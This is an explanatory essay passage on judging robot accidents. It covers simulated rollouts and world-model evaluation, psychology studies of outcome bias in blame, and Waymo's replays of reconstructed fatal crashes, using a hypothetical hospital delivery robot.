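Retraining is reasonable for comparing research models but a serious problem for judging an accident, because the evaluator would be running a changed copy of the policy. The changes that help it process simulated images might also affect how it reacts to a person. A manufacturer could avoid this by including simulated images in the original training, so that the evaluator tests the same file that runs on the hospital's robots.

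Two other projects from 2025 offer weaker support. The study of soft objects that overlaid simulated images on a live camera stream also used Gaussian splatting, but Jain and colleagues point out that it evaluated single-task policies in scenes from their training data. An accident may well happen in a situation that wasn't in the training data. RobotArena Infinity, which turns real robot footage into simulated tests, checked its results against real robots on only one task. It also copies the background from a real image, which doesn't work if the camera moves, as a delivery robot's cameras do.

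### When the simulation breaks down

*RoboWorld* has the highest correlation in the table, but that figure depends partly on how the researchers scored runs in which the video model made errors. They ran 4,186 30-second rollouts, and GPT-4o, which can interpret images, scored each one from 0 to 5. If the object disappeared after the robot touched it, the run could still earn 3 or 4 points because the policy had acted correctly. When the researchers scored only success or failure, the correlation between the simulated and real rank orders fell from 0.970 to 0.922.

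Partial credit makes sense for skill, but it has no obvious equivalent for injuries. If a visitor vanishes from the simulation just as B's robot reaches her, the evaluator can't tell whether the robot would have hit her. Discarding such runs would make the estimated injury rate too low. Choromanski and colleagues found that contact between objects is among the hardest things for their video model to simulate, so the discarded runs would include a disproportionate share of those in which the robot was about to touch someone. It would be safer to report two injury rates, one counting every broken run as an injury and one counting none of them.

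The 100 hours of computing for *RoboWorld* come to about 86 seconds per rollout, so 2,995 harm-free runs would take about 72 hours. That is feasible, but if the video model made a visitor disappear even once in a thousand runs, it could hide as many injuries as A causes.

The researchers also used an image editor to move the starting scenes into eight unusual places, including an operating room and a spacecraft. The correlation with the real leaderboard was still 0.970. Because the leaderboard's real runs didn't take place in operating rooms or spacecraft, this result shows only that the new surroundings had little effect on the simulated ranking. The experiment didn't test whether real robots would keep the same order there.

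Not every video model does this well. When Jain and colleagues tested Ctrl-World, an openly available model, its videos often contained invented details while the robot was handling objects. It also ranked policies poorly, with a rank violation of 0.22. A hospital would therefore need evidence about the particular simulator it uses, preferably gathered in its own corridors.

### Absolute rates are less reliable

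Choromanski and colleagues found that their simulated success rates were lower than the real ones, both in ordinary scenes and in scenes with new objects or backgrounds. Wang and colleagues found that theirs were slightly higher than the real ones on three of four tasks. Because the direction of the error varies even among video models, an evaluator can't apply a standard correction to simulated results.

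Wang and colleagues argue that their simulator's error doesn't make it less useful, because a policy that does much better in simulation will probably do better in reality too. That helps a developer decide which version to keep training, but a hospital that has promised to keep injuries below one in a thousand passages can't use it to check whether a policy meets that limit.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* gives the most detailed figures. It tests two pick-and-place policies, with scores from 0 for never grasping the object to 1 for complete success. Each correlation below compares a single policy's real and simulated scores across different objects and starting positions. Matching these scores in simulation is harder than ranking policies by their averages.

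| Policy and test | Real score | Simulated score, same cases | Simulated score, other cases | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on one task | 0.246 | 0.188 | 0.174 | 0.70 |
| General-purpose, four starting positions | 0.825 | 0.820 | 0.772 | 0.59 |
| General-purpose, three easier positions | 0.983 | 0.932 | 0.928 | −0.05 |

In the last row, the real policy fell short of a perfect score by 0.017 and the simulated one by 0.068, four times as much, even though the scores differ by only about five percentage points. An injury rate is also a shortfall from a perfect record, so an error of that size can multiply it. A simulator that overstated injuries by five percentage points would give A a rate of 5.1% instead of 0.1%.

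The correlation was −0.05 because almost every trial succeeded. The few real failures were unrelated to the simulated ones, so the simulator could not predict which objects would cause trouble. Choromanski and colleagues had a similar problem because all their policies did badly with unfamiliar objects, which made the policies harder to tell apart.

Injuries are rare under any policy a hospital would consider, so the good ranking results may not hold for injury rates. Policy B's rate is twenty times policy A's, and a simulator would have to be very poor to reverse their order. But policy C's rate of 0.5% is only 0.4 percentage points above A's, so a simulator that understated injuries on C's route by half a percentage point would rank C first.

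### Correcting the simulator with real trials

One way to deal with a biased simulator is to measure the bias on a small number of real trials and subtract it. This is the main idea of SureSim, the method in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. It has five steps:

1. Draw a large set of situations at random from those that the robot is expected to meet.
2. Choose a few of them at random, and run the policy in each one both on the real robot and in simulation.
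3. Subtract each simulated score from the real score for the same situation, and average the differences.
4. Run the policy in all the other situations in simulation only, and average those scores.
5. Add the average difference from step 3 to the average from step 4, and calculate a confidence interval for the result.

In its simplest form, with n paired situations and N further simulated ones, the estimate is

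(average of N simulated scores) + (average of n real-minus-simulated differences)

For the policy in the first row of the table, the researchers used 60 paired objects and 700 simulated ones. On the paired objects, the policy averaged 0.246 on the real robot and 0.188 in simulation, a difference of 0.058. Adding this difference to the average of the other simulated scores gives 0.174 + 0.058 = 0.232.

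The 60 real scores alone give 0.246, so adding simulation hardly changes the estimate, but it does make it more precise. With real trials only, the 90% confidence interval was 0.187 wide on average. SureSim, which uses a slightly more efficient version of the formula, reduced this to 0.16. Reaching the same precision without simulation would have required more real trials, and SureSim reduced the number needed by more than 25%. For the second row of the table, the reduction was just over 20%.

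The method helps only if the differences vary less than the real scores do. In the first test, the variance was 0.104 for the real scores and 0.054 for the differences. In the third, the variances were 0.014 and 0.029, so the simulator added noise and the researchers would have done better to ignore it. They could tell this from the paired trials, before spending money on thousands of simulations.

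Adding more simulated runs also eventually stops helping. In a test with up to 50,000 simulated runs, SureSim came close to its best possible precision within 5,000, because having only 60 real trials limits how precisely it can measure the simulator's bias. SureSim still improves on the method of Vincent and colleagues, which requires the evaluator to state in advance how far the simulator might be wrong.

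Rare harm is much harder to estimate. Suppose one passage in 1,000 ends in injury, and the hospital pairs 1,000 real passages of A's robot with 1,000 simulated ones. There is a 37% chance that none of the real passages ends in injury, and the injury rate estimated from them has a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points, as large as the rate itself. The correction to the simulated rate would be about as uncertain, unless the simulator could predict which passages end in injury. The hospital also cannot deliberately cause injuries to calibrate a simulator.

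### What a single replay can show

SureSim needs the simulated and real scores for the same situation to agree reasonably well. The researchers call predicting the result from one particular starting position "extremely challenging", so they averaged over 20 nearby simulated starts for each real trial. They also gave the policy the same random seed in simulation and on the real robot, so that it drew the same random numbers.

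Comparing simulated with real outcomes is difficult partly because real outcomes vary by chance. Repeated real trials from the same starting position can end differently, because the policy may react to slight changes in lighting or object position. Even a perfect simulator would then fail to match the outcome of many single trials.

Suppose half of the people behind the blind corner step out early and half step out late. Policy B hits 10% of the early ones and 70% of the late ones, which gives the usual average of 40%. A perfect simulator includes the right kind of person in each rollout and uses the right collision probability. If the evaluator pairs each real passage with one rollout, the correlation between the outcomes is still only 0.375, because the two outcomes are independent for a given kind of person. Averaging 20 rollouts for each real passage raises the correlation to about 0.59.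 It can't go above about 0.61, however many rollouts are used, because each real passage still happens only once.

Even a perfect simulator would show A's robot missing the visitor in 98% of replays that redraw the chance factors, so an investigator who replays the accident once and sees no injury has little reason to reject the simulator. A replay that ends in injury isn't strong evidence for the simulator either, particularly if somebody adjusted the reconstruction until it did. Wu and colleagues got exact agreement in every episode, but they were comparing two versions of the same simulation.

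Other parts of the record are better for checking the simulator. The investigator can feed the logged sensor readings into the policy and see whether it chooses the logged actions, which tests the file and the log without simulating the corridor. They can also compare the robot's speed and braking point in the rollouts with those in the log, since these probably depend less on chance than whether the robot hits someone. Over many passages, they can compare the simulator's injury rates with the real ones.

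Averaging over nearby starting positions gives an injury rate for situations like this one, but the rate depends on how large an area those positions come from. The researchers' two-centimetre square suits an object on a table. If the accident happened only because the visitor's walking stick was one centimetre further out than usual, averaging over a square that size would hide the cause. A much larger area would include people the robot could easily have avoided. The evaluator could try several sizes and report whether the injury rate changes, which would show how much the accident depended on small details.

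### Task success and harm to people

Nearly all the comparisons so far measure whether a robot completes its task. Jain and colleagues award points for reaching the tape, picking it up and putting it in the container, so a robot arm that knocked someone's hand aside on the way would still get full marks. A ranking of policies by success can be the reverse of a ranking by safety. Policy B, for example, keeps its speed at the corner, so it would probably deliver on time more often than A.

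The experiments also involve robot arms, which are in some ways harder to simulate than a delivery robot. Jain and colleagues note that earlier work evaluated navigation policies in realistic reconstructions of indoor spaces, and that handling objects demands more realism because the robot is in close contact with its surroundings. But the hospital wants to know what happens when the delivery robot makes contact, and what people do just before. Simulations of automated cars are closer to this case because they score collisions directly.

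The study by Choromanski and colleagues is an exception, because it includes safety tests. The researchers edited hazards into images of a robot's table and paired each image with an instruction. An AI model then kept only the scenes that contained a hazard and an ambiguity, and in which neither the image nor the instruction alone was enough to tell what would be safe. The researchers ran their strongest policy in these scenes and looked for dangerous behaviour.

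In one simulated scene, a person's hand was near a red block, and when the robot was told to grab the block quickly, its gripper touched the hand. In another, the robot was told to close a laptop and did so with a pair of scissors still in it, which could have broken the screen. The researchers then set up both scenes with real props, and the real robot did the same things.

This is direct evidence that a simulator can reveal a danger to people before anyone gets hurt. But the study gives no harm rates, so it doesn't show how often the robot would touch a hand, in simulation or in reality. The researchers also searched deliberately for dangerous scenes, then used props to recreate the ones in which the simulated robot had behaved dangerously. This confirms those particular dangers, but to find out how many the simulator misses, they would also have to recreate scenes in which the simulated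 robot behaved safely and check whether the real one did too.

A hospital could test injury rates in a similar way, by moving a padded dummy out from the side corridor on every passage. With 95% confidence, about 92 passages would be enough to measure B's 40% hit rate to within ten percentage points, and about 750 to measure A's 2% rate to within one percentage point. The evaluator could compare the measured rates with the simulated ones, then multiply the measured rates by how often people really stand behind the corner. The dummy would not jump back or freeze at the sight of the robot, though, so the test would check the simulator's model of the robot but not its model of the visitor.

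## Experiments on how people judge lucky and unlucky agents

A harm rate of 0.1% will not count in policy A's favor if the panel reviewing its accident considers only the injured visitor. Psychologists have measured how much an outcome affects people's judgments, and whether it affects them less when people also see a different outcome or learn how likely the harm was. Their experiments use short written stories, mostly about human agents.

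### One outcome or two

The outcome effect is the tendency to judge the same conduct more harshly when it ends badly. Kneer and Machery (2019) studied it in *No luck for moral luck* with a story about a mother who leaves her two-year-old son beside a bath for five minutes while she answers the phone. In one version, the mother, Anna, returns to find her son drowned, and in the other, the mother, Beth, finds hers standing where she left him.

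In one experiment, 196 people in the United States each read about only one of the mothers. In another, 95 people read about both. Everyone answered on seven-point scales. The table gives the outcome effect as Cohen's d, the difference between the average ratings divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

| Judgment | Effect when people read one story | Effect when people read both | Share who rated both mothers alike |
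|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 0.44 | 0.16 | 89% |
| Blame | 0.39 | 0.24 | 87% |
| Permissibility | 0.26 (not significant) | 0.06 (not significant) | 96% |
| Punishment | 0.79 | 0.47 | 64% |

Reading both stories shrank every effect, and most people gave the two mothers the same rating. The main exception was punishment, on which more than a third still rated them differently.

Kneer and Machery found the same pattern with a toymaker who buys paint from a supplier with a history of lead problems and doesn't test it. In one version three children die, and in the other the paint is harmless. Of 320 people who read both versions, 83% blamed the two toymakers equally, but only 55% gave them the same punishment. The results were similar when 140 people read about a single toymaker and imagined both endings. This second design is closer to a set of rollouts, because the agent and his knowledge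 are identical in both endings.

Kneer and Machery conclude that very few people who compare a lucky agent with an unlucky one blame the unlucky one more, though philosophers usually assume that people do. They therefore think the conflict with the Control Principle mostly disappears. Asking the same question about Anna and then about Beth may encourage people to give the same answer, but about three quarters of 121 other people, who saw only the general principle and no stories, agreed that chance should make no difference to wrongness or blame.

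The hospital's panel is like the people who read only one story. It reviews what one robot did on one day, and nobody shows it B's uneventful passage to compare with A's accident.

### Why a bad outcome raises blame

In a further experiment, 566 people each read about one mother and answered questions about what she knew and how likely an accident had been. They didn't think Anna had known more than Beth. But they put the probability of an accident at 59% on average if the boy drowned and 47% if he didn't, and they agreed more strongly that Anna *should* have expected one, meaning they thought her more negligent. In the toymaker story, the effect of the outcome on wrongness and blame was no longer significant once Kneer and Machery allowed for perceived negligence and probability, but the effect on punishment remained.

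Kneer and Machery regard the higher estimate as hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was more likely all along because it happened. Negligence depends on the risk at the time of the action, and the drowning doesn't change that risk. However, an outcome can also be evidence of the risk (the epistemic argument). Suppose a reader first estimates the risk at 53.5%, with an uncertainty (standard deviation) of 17 percentage points. Bayes's rule then gives about 59% after a drowning and 47% after a safe return, which match the averages in the experiment.

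Comparing the two designs can't show which of these explanations is right. People who read both stories know that the same conduct led to both outcomes, so they can't infer from either outcome how the mothers differed. Reasonable readers would therefore also show a large effect of outcome when they read one story and little or none when they read both.

The dispute matters less for a robot, because ten thousand rollouts from a trusted simulator are stronger evidence about its policy than one injury. A panel member who sees those rollouts and still thinks A is much more dangerous because of the accident is mistaken on either account.

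### Giving judges a probability

*Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* (Kneer and Skoczeń, 2023) reports ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 people in total. In the main story, a strawberry farmer houses her workers near a river that flooded two years ago. She took precautions in the following years, but this year she expects no flood and spends the money on the workers' kitchens. Either the river stays low, or a downpour "that nobody saw coming" kills a worker and his two children.

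Among people who read only one ending, those who read about the flood judged a flood more probable (d = 0.66) and agreed less that the farmer had good reasons to expect none (0.78). They also gave higher ratings of negligence (0.61), blame (0.70) and punishment (1.18). The lower agreement about the farmer's reasons is hard to defend as reasonable learning, because the story states that nobody foresaw the downpour. Perceived risk and negligence again accounted for most of the effect on blame, but about two thirds of the effect on punishment came directly from the outcome.

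Kneer and Skoczeń then tried three ways of reducing the effect:

- **Probability anchoring:** people estimated the risk before they learned the outcome, then judged the farmer.
- **Counterfactual priming:** people read both endings and then learned which one had happened.
- **Probability stabilizing:** people read that an expert witness had put the chance of a flood that year at 5%.

The researchers repeated everything with a second story, in which a man tests a repaired car by speeding through an intersection on a usually deserted highway. Depending on the version, he meets nobody or hits another car and injures its driver.

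| What people had to go on | Blame, flood | Punishment, flood | Blame, speeding | Punishment, speeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One outcome | 0.70 | 1.18 | 0.52 | 1.45 |
| Two agents side by side | 0.49 | 0.63 | Below 0.28 | 0.74 |
| Their own estimate first | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Both endings, then the real one | 0.48 | 0.44 | Not significant | 0.91 |
| An expert's probability | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 1.12 |

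When Kneer and Skoczeń pooled the two stories, anchoring had no significant influence on the outcome effect for blame, whereas priming and stabilizing both reduced it. The anchoring result counts against any plan to have the panel write down an estimate of A's risk before it hears about the accident, because people apparently revise their estimates once they know what happened.

Kneer and Skoczeń say that the expert's probability worked best. It removed the significant differences in perceived risk and negligence, but the table shows that no method was clearly best for blame. The remaining effect on blame was smaller with the expert's probability in the flood story and smaller with the alternative ending in the speeding story.

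Of these tests, the one with the expert's 5% figure comes closest to giving a panel a harm rate. But the 5% is the chance of a flood, which the farmer doesn't influence, and readers still had to decide whether ignoring that risk was careless. A harm rate already reflects how the robot behaves. The hospital can also show the panel A's 0.1% next to B's 2%, a comparison the farmer's judges didn't have.

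People don't always use a number they are given. More than half of the participants put the objective probability of a flood above the 5% they had just read. Kneer and Skoczeń suggest that a more prominent figure would work better. Members of the hospital's panel might likewise read "0.1%" and still think that A often hits people, so it would be worth asking them to repeat the rate before they decide.

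An alternative ending has a different weakness, because it shows that things could have gone otherwise but not how often they would. If the panel watches one clip in which A's robot hits the visitor and one in which it doesn't, the accident seems to have had a 50% chance of happening. The same two clips would give the same impression of B. The method therefore brings the panel's judgments of the lucky and unlucky agents closer together, but doesn't make either judgment correct.

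Kneer and Skoczeń warn that an expert's figure is so influential that courts must be careful about who supplies it. In the United States and Britain each party presents its own experts, while in much of continental Europe the judge can appoint one. With robots, two honest experts could estimate A's harm rate at 0.1% or 2%, depending on which passages they count. A panel that hears only one figure would probably accept it.

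### Negligence, outcome and punishment

In *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments*, Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin (2023) asked whether perceived negligence explains the whole outcome effect. In their first experiment, 300 people, most of them British, read about Peter Garmess, who hears noises upstairs in a house that should be empty. He goes up with a baseball bat or a gun and, in his daughter's bedroom, kills a man who turns out to be either a burglar or her boyfriend.

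When Garmess killed the boyfriend, ratings of punishment rose by 2.0 points, wrongness by about 1.8 and blame by 1.1, on scales from 0 to 10. People also judged him more negligent, although he had done exactly the same thing in both cases. After controlling for perceived negligence, Nobes and colleagues found no significant direct effect of the outcome on punishment or wrongness, and a slightly negative one on blame.

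These ratings can't show which judgment came first. Alicke and colleagues, who introduced the Garmess story in the 1980s, hold that people blame whoever causes a bad outcome and then justify the blame by calling that person negligent. That would produce much the same correlations. If they are right, evidence that A slows down at corners might not lower the blame for its accident, because the blame wasn't based on a belief that A was careless.

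A dead burglar is also a bad outcome, so the first experiment may have understated the influence of luck. In the second experiment, with 241 people, the burglar escaped unharmed, and Garmess was sometimes unarmed and only called out. Negligence still affected every judgment, but the outcome now also had a strong direct effect on punishment.

In an earlier study by Nobes and Martin, people judged a driver who steered through a pile of leaves hiding either sticks or two children. 3.1% wanted to jail the driver who ran over sticks, while 79.8% wanted at least several months in jail for the one who ran over the children. When the story also varied how carefully she drove, most people chose severe punishment only if she was negligent and the children were there.

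By that standard, people would not severely punish either hospital robot for the day in the example, because A's robot did harm despite being careful and B's was careless but did no harm. This pattern resembles Otsuka's view that a bad result increases blame only for someone already at fault. Showing the panel both harm rates might therefore clear A without producing much anger at B. People probably won't feel that B deserves punishment until B's robot hits someone, even if the hospital waits for them to feel that way.

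Nobes and Martin also found that people judged the driver equally negligent whether they read that she was negligent or read nothing about how careful she was. An accident report will likely have the same effect if it states only that A's robot struck a visitor. The report should also state that the robot had slowed down, which investigators can confirm from the log without running any rollouts.

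### When the agent is a robot

Stuart and Kneer found signs that people would blame A's robot too little, though the hospital might expect them to blame it too much. They gave 513 people a story about Jarvis, who manages potato fields and uses a fertilizer that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis is a human employee, a company or a robot, and either knows about the pollution or doesn't. Many people fall seriously ill if the season is dry, and nobody does if it is rainy.

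In both versions with harm, participants blamed the robot less than the employee or the company. They also blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did, which Stuart and Kneer call the inverse outcome effect. Participants' judgments of how much the robot knew followed a similar pattern.

The evidence for the inverse effect, in which harm reduces the blame a robot receives, is weak. The difference between the harmful and harmless versions was only just significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = 0.047) and was not significant when it didn't (p = 0.078). Each of the twelve versions had only about 43 readers. The influence of the outcome did differ between the three kinds of agent overall (p < 0.001), so it is safer to conclude that harm adds less blame for a robot than for other agents. Even this conclusion rests on a single story, and the experiment needs repeating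 with other robots and other kinds of harm.

Stuart and Kneer favour the explanation that after real harm, people want to find a responsible human and hold back from blaming the machine. If nobody is hurt, they have no reason to look for anyone else. But *Hiding Behind Machines* reports that people may be more lenient towards someone whose delegated task ends badly if they gave it to a machine rather than a person. So when people blame a robot less, they don't necessarily blame the human who put it to work more. After A's accident, the hospital could find that people blame the robot less than they would a porter, and blame the manager who bought it less than one who had given the job to a porter.

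Stuart and Kneer also warn that training robots on human blame could push them towards riskier behaviour if people blame a robot less when the risks it takes cause harm. Feedback based on the harm rate over many rollouts would avoid this, because B would get the same bad score whether or not it had hit anyone that day.

### From written stories to rollouts

No participants in these experiments saw a robot's rollouts. They read a few paragraphs and received at most one probability, so we can't tell from these results how a panel would react to dozens of clips.

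Clips alone would convey rare harm poorly. If the panel watches 50 randomly chosen passages by each robot, it has about a 35% chance of seeing no injury. If every clip has somebody behind the corner, the panel will see about one injury by A and 20 by B, which makes the difference obvious but exaggerates both harm rates. The panel therefore needs the overall rates as well, but we can't tell from the written experiments whether people would give a number as much weight as footage of a person being knocked down.

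Rollouts could also influence judgments of intention. *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation* (2025) cites a computational model by Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg that derives people's judgments of responsibility from counterfactual simulations and inferred intentions. If people already judge each other partly by imagining what else could have happened, rollouts would give them evidence in place of some of that imagining.

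*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes an earlier model by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, who compared it with human judgments of many moral dilemmas. They define what an agent intends as the smallest set of results that explains its choice, meaning that if those results were fixed in advance, some other action would have been at least as good. If B's parcel were certain to arrive on time, B would lose nothing by slowing down at the corner, so punctuality explains why B keeps its speed. If the visitor's injury were certain instead, B would still gain time by going fast, so the injury doesn't explain B's speed and B doesn't intend it. An evaluator could test whether punctuality explains B's speed by giving B a generous deadline in simulation, though a policy that learned to hurry in training might keep hurrying even when it has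 plenty of time.

A direct test of the proposal would randomly assign people to see A either have an accident or pass without incident, with or without the rollouts and the harm rate. It should do the same for B, because good evidence should raise concern about B even when nothing happens, as well as lower concern about A after an accident. Participants should also say whether they would withdraw the policy, since that decision may depend less on the outcome than decisions about punishment do.

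If the rollouts reduced the outcome effect on blame from 0.70 to 0.38, as the expert's probability did in the flood story, such a test would need about 300 people in each of a policy's four groups. That would give it an 80% chance of detecting the reduction at the 5% significance level. The flood experiments had about 85 people per group, so a single experiment of that size could easily miss a real improvement.

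Results from people may not apply to a language model used to score runs, such as GPT-4o in *RoboWorld*. An evaluator can check the model for an outcome effect by giving it the same record twice with only the ending changed. The two versions should go in separate sessions, because a model that sees both endings together might score the conduct consistently, as most people did with Anna and Beth, but still score it more harshly when it sees only the version with the accident.

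## Replaying reconstructed fatal crashes with a different driver

The robotaxi company Waymo has come closest in practice to the hospital's procedure, by simulating real fatal crashes with its own software driving. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) reconstructed the fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017, then simulated what would have happened if the software had replaced each driver, one at a time. The software dates from February 2021, so the results are a poor guide to Waymo's cars today, but the design shows what re-running a real accident involves.

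### From the police file to the simulator

Chandler had 107 fatal crashes in those ten years. Waymo obtained usable records for 92, and an outside engineering firm reconstructed all but one of these, which it couldn't reconstruct because the road had changed too much. The firm's engineers didn't know who would run the simulations or why. They used police reports, photographs, witness statements and sometimes a car's data recorder to work out one version of each crash, with the paths and speeds of everyone involved.

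Scanlon and colleagues then left out the roles that Waymo's car could not have taken, such as those of motorcyclists, heavy vehicles and cars on roads with a speed limit above 45 mph. That left 72 crashes and 91 roles. They labeled the driver in each role an initiator or a responder, without implying legal fault. The 52 initiators made the first surprising move, for example by running a red light, and the 39 responders had to react to it.

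For a typical crash between two cars, the replacement went as follows:

1. Remove one driver, and work out where the two cars would have met if neither had reacted to the other.
2. Time the simulated Waymo car to reach that point together with the other car, at a speed it would choose for itself.
3. Start it far enough back that its sensors can't yet detect the other car.
4. Let the software drive. The other car follows its path without braking or swerving, even if the real driver did one of these.
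5. Repeat the simulation five times and keep the worst result.

Without the timing adjustment, a Waymo car that kept to the speed limit might avoid a speeding driver's crash just because it arrived later. The adjustment has the same effect as keeping the visitor behind the corner in every rollout.

| Role that Waymo's software took | Crashes avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator (52) | 52 (100%) | 0 | 0 |
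| Responder (39) | 32 (82%) | 4 (10%) | 3 (8%) |

In the three unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind. In 20 of the 32 crashes it avoided as responder, the car did not have to brake hard or steer sharply, often because it had slowed down early.

To score the remaining collisions, Scanlon and colleagues estimated the probability of a serious injury from the speed and direction of impact. In the four crashes that became less severe, all involving someone turning left across the car's path, that probability fell from between 11% and 48% to between 0.7% and 37%. Somebody died in each of the four original crashes, even though the estimated probability of serious injury was below 50%. This method therefore compares the drivers by the harm their impacts tend to cause, rather than by the actual death.

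### One bad day against a second chance

The study gives Waymo's software an advantage unrelated to how well it drives. The human drivers are in the data because their encounters ended in a death. Suppose human responders fail to avoid a fatal crash in one of every thousand similar encounters, purely by chance. The police files would contain only those failures, so a second human driver of equal skill would avoid 99.9% of them.

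Real crashes are only partly due to chance. Police reported that many of the drivers were impaired, and hardly any driver could avoid being hit from behind at a red light. But the 82% combines the effect of better driving with the benefit of a second try, and the study doesn't separate the two, so a fair comparison has to re-run the human driver as well.

The simulations also don't produce a distribution of outcomes; each crash gets a yes or no, where the hospital's procedure would give a probability. The five runs of each crash gave almost identical results because the simulated sensors always performed at their average level and the other car never left its path. Scanlon and colleagues varied almost nothing except some uncertain traffic-light timings. They acknowledge that the car avoided some crashes only narrowly, and that slightly different speeds or positions could change the result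 in either direction.

### A human driver who never looks away

In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2022), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues added a reference model of a human driver, NIEON, that could be re-run. NIEON represents a driver who is unimpaired and always has their eyes on the conflict, which makes it more consistent than any real driver.

The model first needs a response time. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) explains that real traffic often has no clear moment from which to start measuring one. A car waiting to turn left may creep forward for several seconds before it is obvious that it won't stop. NIEON measures from the first evidence that contradicts what the driver expected, and its response time increases linearly with the time the surprising evidence takes to build up. It doesn't use a fixed reaction time because, according to Waymo's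 *Benchmarking AV Safety*, that would make people look too slow in sudden emergencies and too quick in gradual ones.

Once NIEON responds, its braking increases at a constant rate for about 0.28 seconds, until the car is slowing by 8.3 metres per second every second. From 30 mph, the car takes about 12.7 metres to stop once braking begins, and each extra second of response time adds 13.4 metres. The simulation tries braking alone, braking while swerving left, and braking while swerving right. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, note that NIEON is scored on the best of the three results, although a real driver would have to pick one.

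Scanlon and colleagues compared Waymo's software with NIEON in the 16 Chandler crashes where Waymo's car, in the responder role, had needed an emergency manoeuvre. Waymo's software avoided 12 of them and removed 93% of the serious injury risk in the original crashes, while NIEON avoided 10 and removed 84%. The software did better mainly because it responded earlier. In three of its six collisions, NIEON had not begun to brake or swerve before impact.

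A difference of two crashes is weak evidence, because if two equally good drivers had different outcomes in two crashes, there would be a one-in-four chance that both differences favored Waymo. The injury estimates are stronger evidence, because the software had a lower injury risk than NIEON in all six crashes that NIEON failed to avoid. But all six involved someone turning left across the car's path, so they provide little evidence about other types of conflict.

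NIEON is also a narrower standard than it appears, because it takes over the car at the speed and position that Waymo's software chose. In one crash, this gave it a higher injury risk than the original human driver, who was travelling slightly below the speed limit. Scanlon and colleagues chose this design to measure emergency responses separately from ordinary caution.

In the hospital example, such a test would have the same flaw as rollouts that start too late. If an attentive porter took over B's robot at B's speed, the porter might hit the visitor about as often as B does, and B would pass. The test must therefore let the porter choose the approach speed too. The same applies when a company cites a reference driver after a single collision, as in Santa Monica.

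### What the script leaves out

An unresponsive other driver usually makes the test harder for Waymo, because real people often brake or swerve at the last moment. But because the other driver follows a script, the simulation also leaves out bad reactions to the automated car, such as a driver expecting it to go first and being surprised when it stops. The police files rarely recorded the surrounding traffic, so the simulated roads also lack many of the vehicles that might have blocked the sensors' view.

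The perfect score as initiator has a similar limitation. Human initiators in Chandler ran red lights, drifted out of their lanes and turned across oncoming traffic. A car that follows traffic rules avoids these mistakes almost by design. Scanlon and colleagues accept that automated cars may make mistakes no human driver makes, and that human crashes are a poor test for them.

Waymo ran all these tests itself. The blind reconstruction guards against the firm shaping a crash to suit its client, and keeping the worst of five runs worked against Waymo's interest. But Waymo's employees built the simulator, decided how to align the cars, fitted the reference driver and chose what to publish. An outsider would need the software and the simulator to repeat the work. The safest conclusion from the two studies is that this version of the software handled these reconstructions well.

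### Wider tests since Chandler

Kusano and colleagues describe the larger testing programme that Waymo used before offering driverless rides in San Francisco and Phoenix. Its scenarios come from human crashes and near misses, Waymo's own driving and experts' analysis of what could go wrong. The software must do at least as well as NIEON in each group of related conflicts, on both collisions and serious injuries, so good results with cars can't offset bad ones with pedestrians. NIEON also responds faster in conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists, which raises the standard for those groups. To check the simulator, Waymo compares the simulated results with the same software's behaviour on a test track.

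The programme tests competence in emergencies. It doesn't weight scenarios by how often they occur, and Kusano and colleagues say they don't intend it to estimate a crash rate.

Two newer benchmarks address other weaknesses of the Chandler design. *BADAS-3.0* (2026) tests driving systems on 100 real dashcam incidents that include near misses as well as collisions, so the sample isn't limited to human drivers who failed. The human drivers' recorded driving passes 44.9% of the time. The same work includes 356 pairs of simulated scenarios, and a system passes a pair only if it avoids the collision and doesn't react when there is no danger. A car that braked for everything could do well on the Chandler crashes but would fail these pairs. In both tests, the hazard still follows a fixed path.

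*ReactBench-AD* (2026) inserts hazards into a vehicle's path and marks a collision as unavoidable if no constant braking of up to 8 metres per second squared could have prevented it. With half a second's warning, 22% of cases in one of its data sets and 28% in the other count as unavoidable. The rule doesn't depend on the system under test, so it helps to separate bad driving from bad luck. But the calculation starts from the vehicle's actual speed, so a collision that a slower approach would have prevented can still count as unavoidable.

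### Fifty million miles without a driver

Waymo's cars have now driven far enough on the road to check some of the predictions made in simulation. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, examined about 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver between 2021 and 2024. They read the crash reports that companies must file with the federal regulator and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They compared the rate of such crashes with the rate of police-reported crashes among human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding motorways.

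Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the human drivers' rate of 4.06 (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%). The rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower, but nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure.

| Type of crash | Avoided in Chandler simulations, as responder | Real Waymo crashes | Real rate compared with human drivers (95% interval) |
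|---|---|---|---|
| At an intersection (on the road: side-on or at an angle) | 17 of 21 | 23 | 61% lower (74% to 41% lower) |
| Hit from behind | 0 of 3 | 13 | 40% lower (65% lower to 3% higher) |
| With a pedestrian | 10 of 10 | 1 | 76% lower (97% lower to 69% higher) |
| With a cyclist | 3 of 3 | 3 | 19% higher (62% lower to 269% higher) |

The simulations give the share of fatal encounters that the car escaped, while the road record gives crashes of every severity per mile, including any that Waymo's car started. Both favour Waymo at intersections. For pedestrians and cyclists, the perfect simulated scores come from 13 cases and the road record from four crashes, so neither is much evidence for or against the other.

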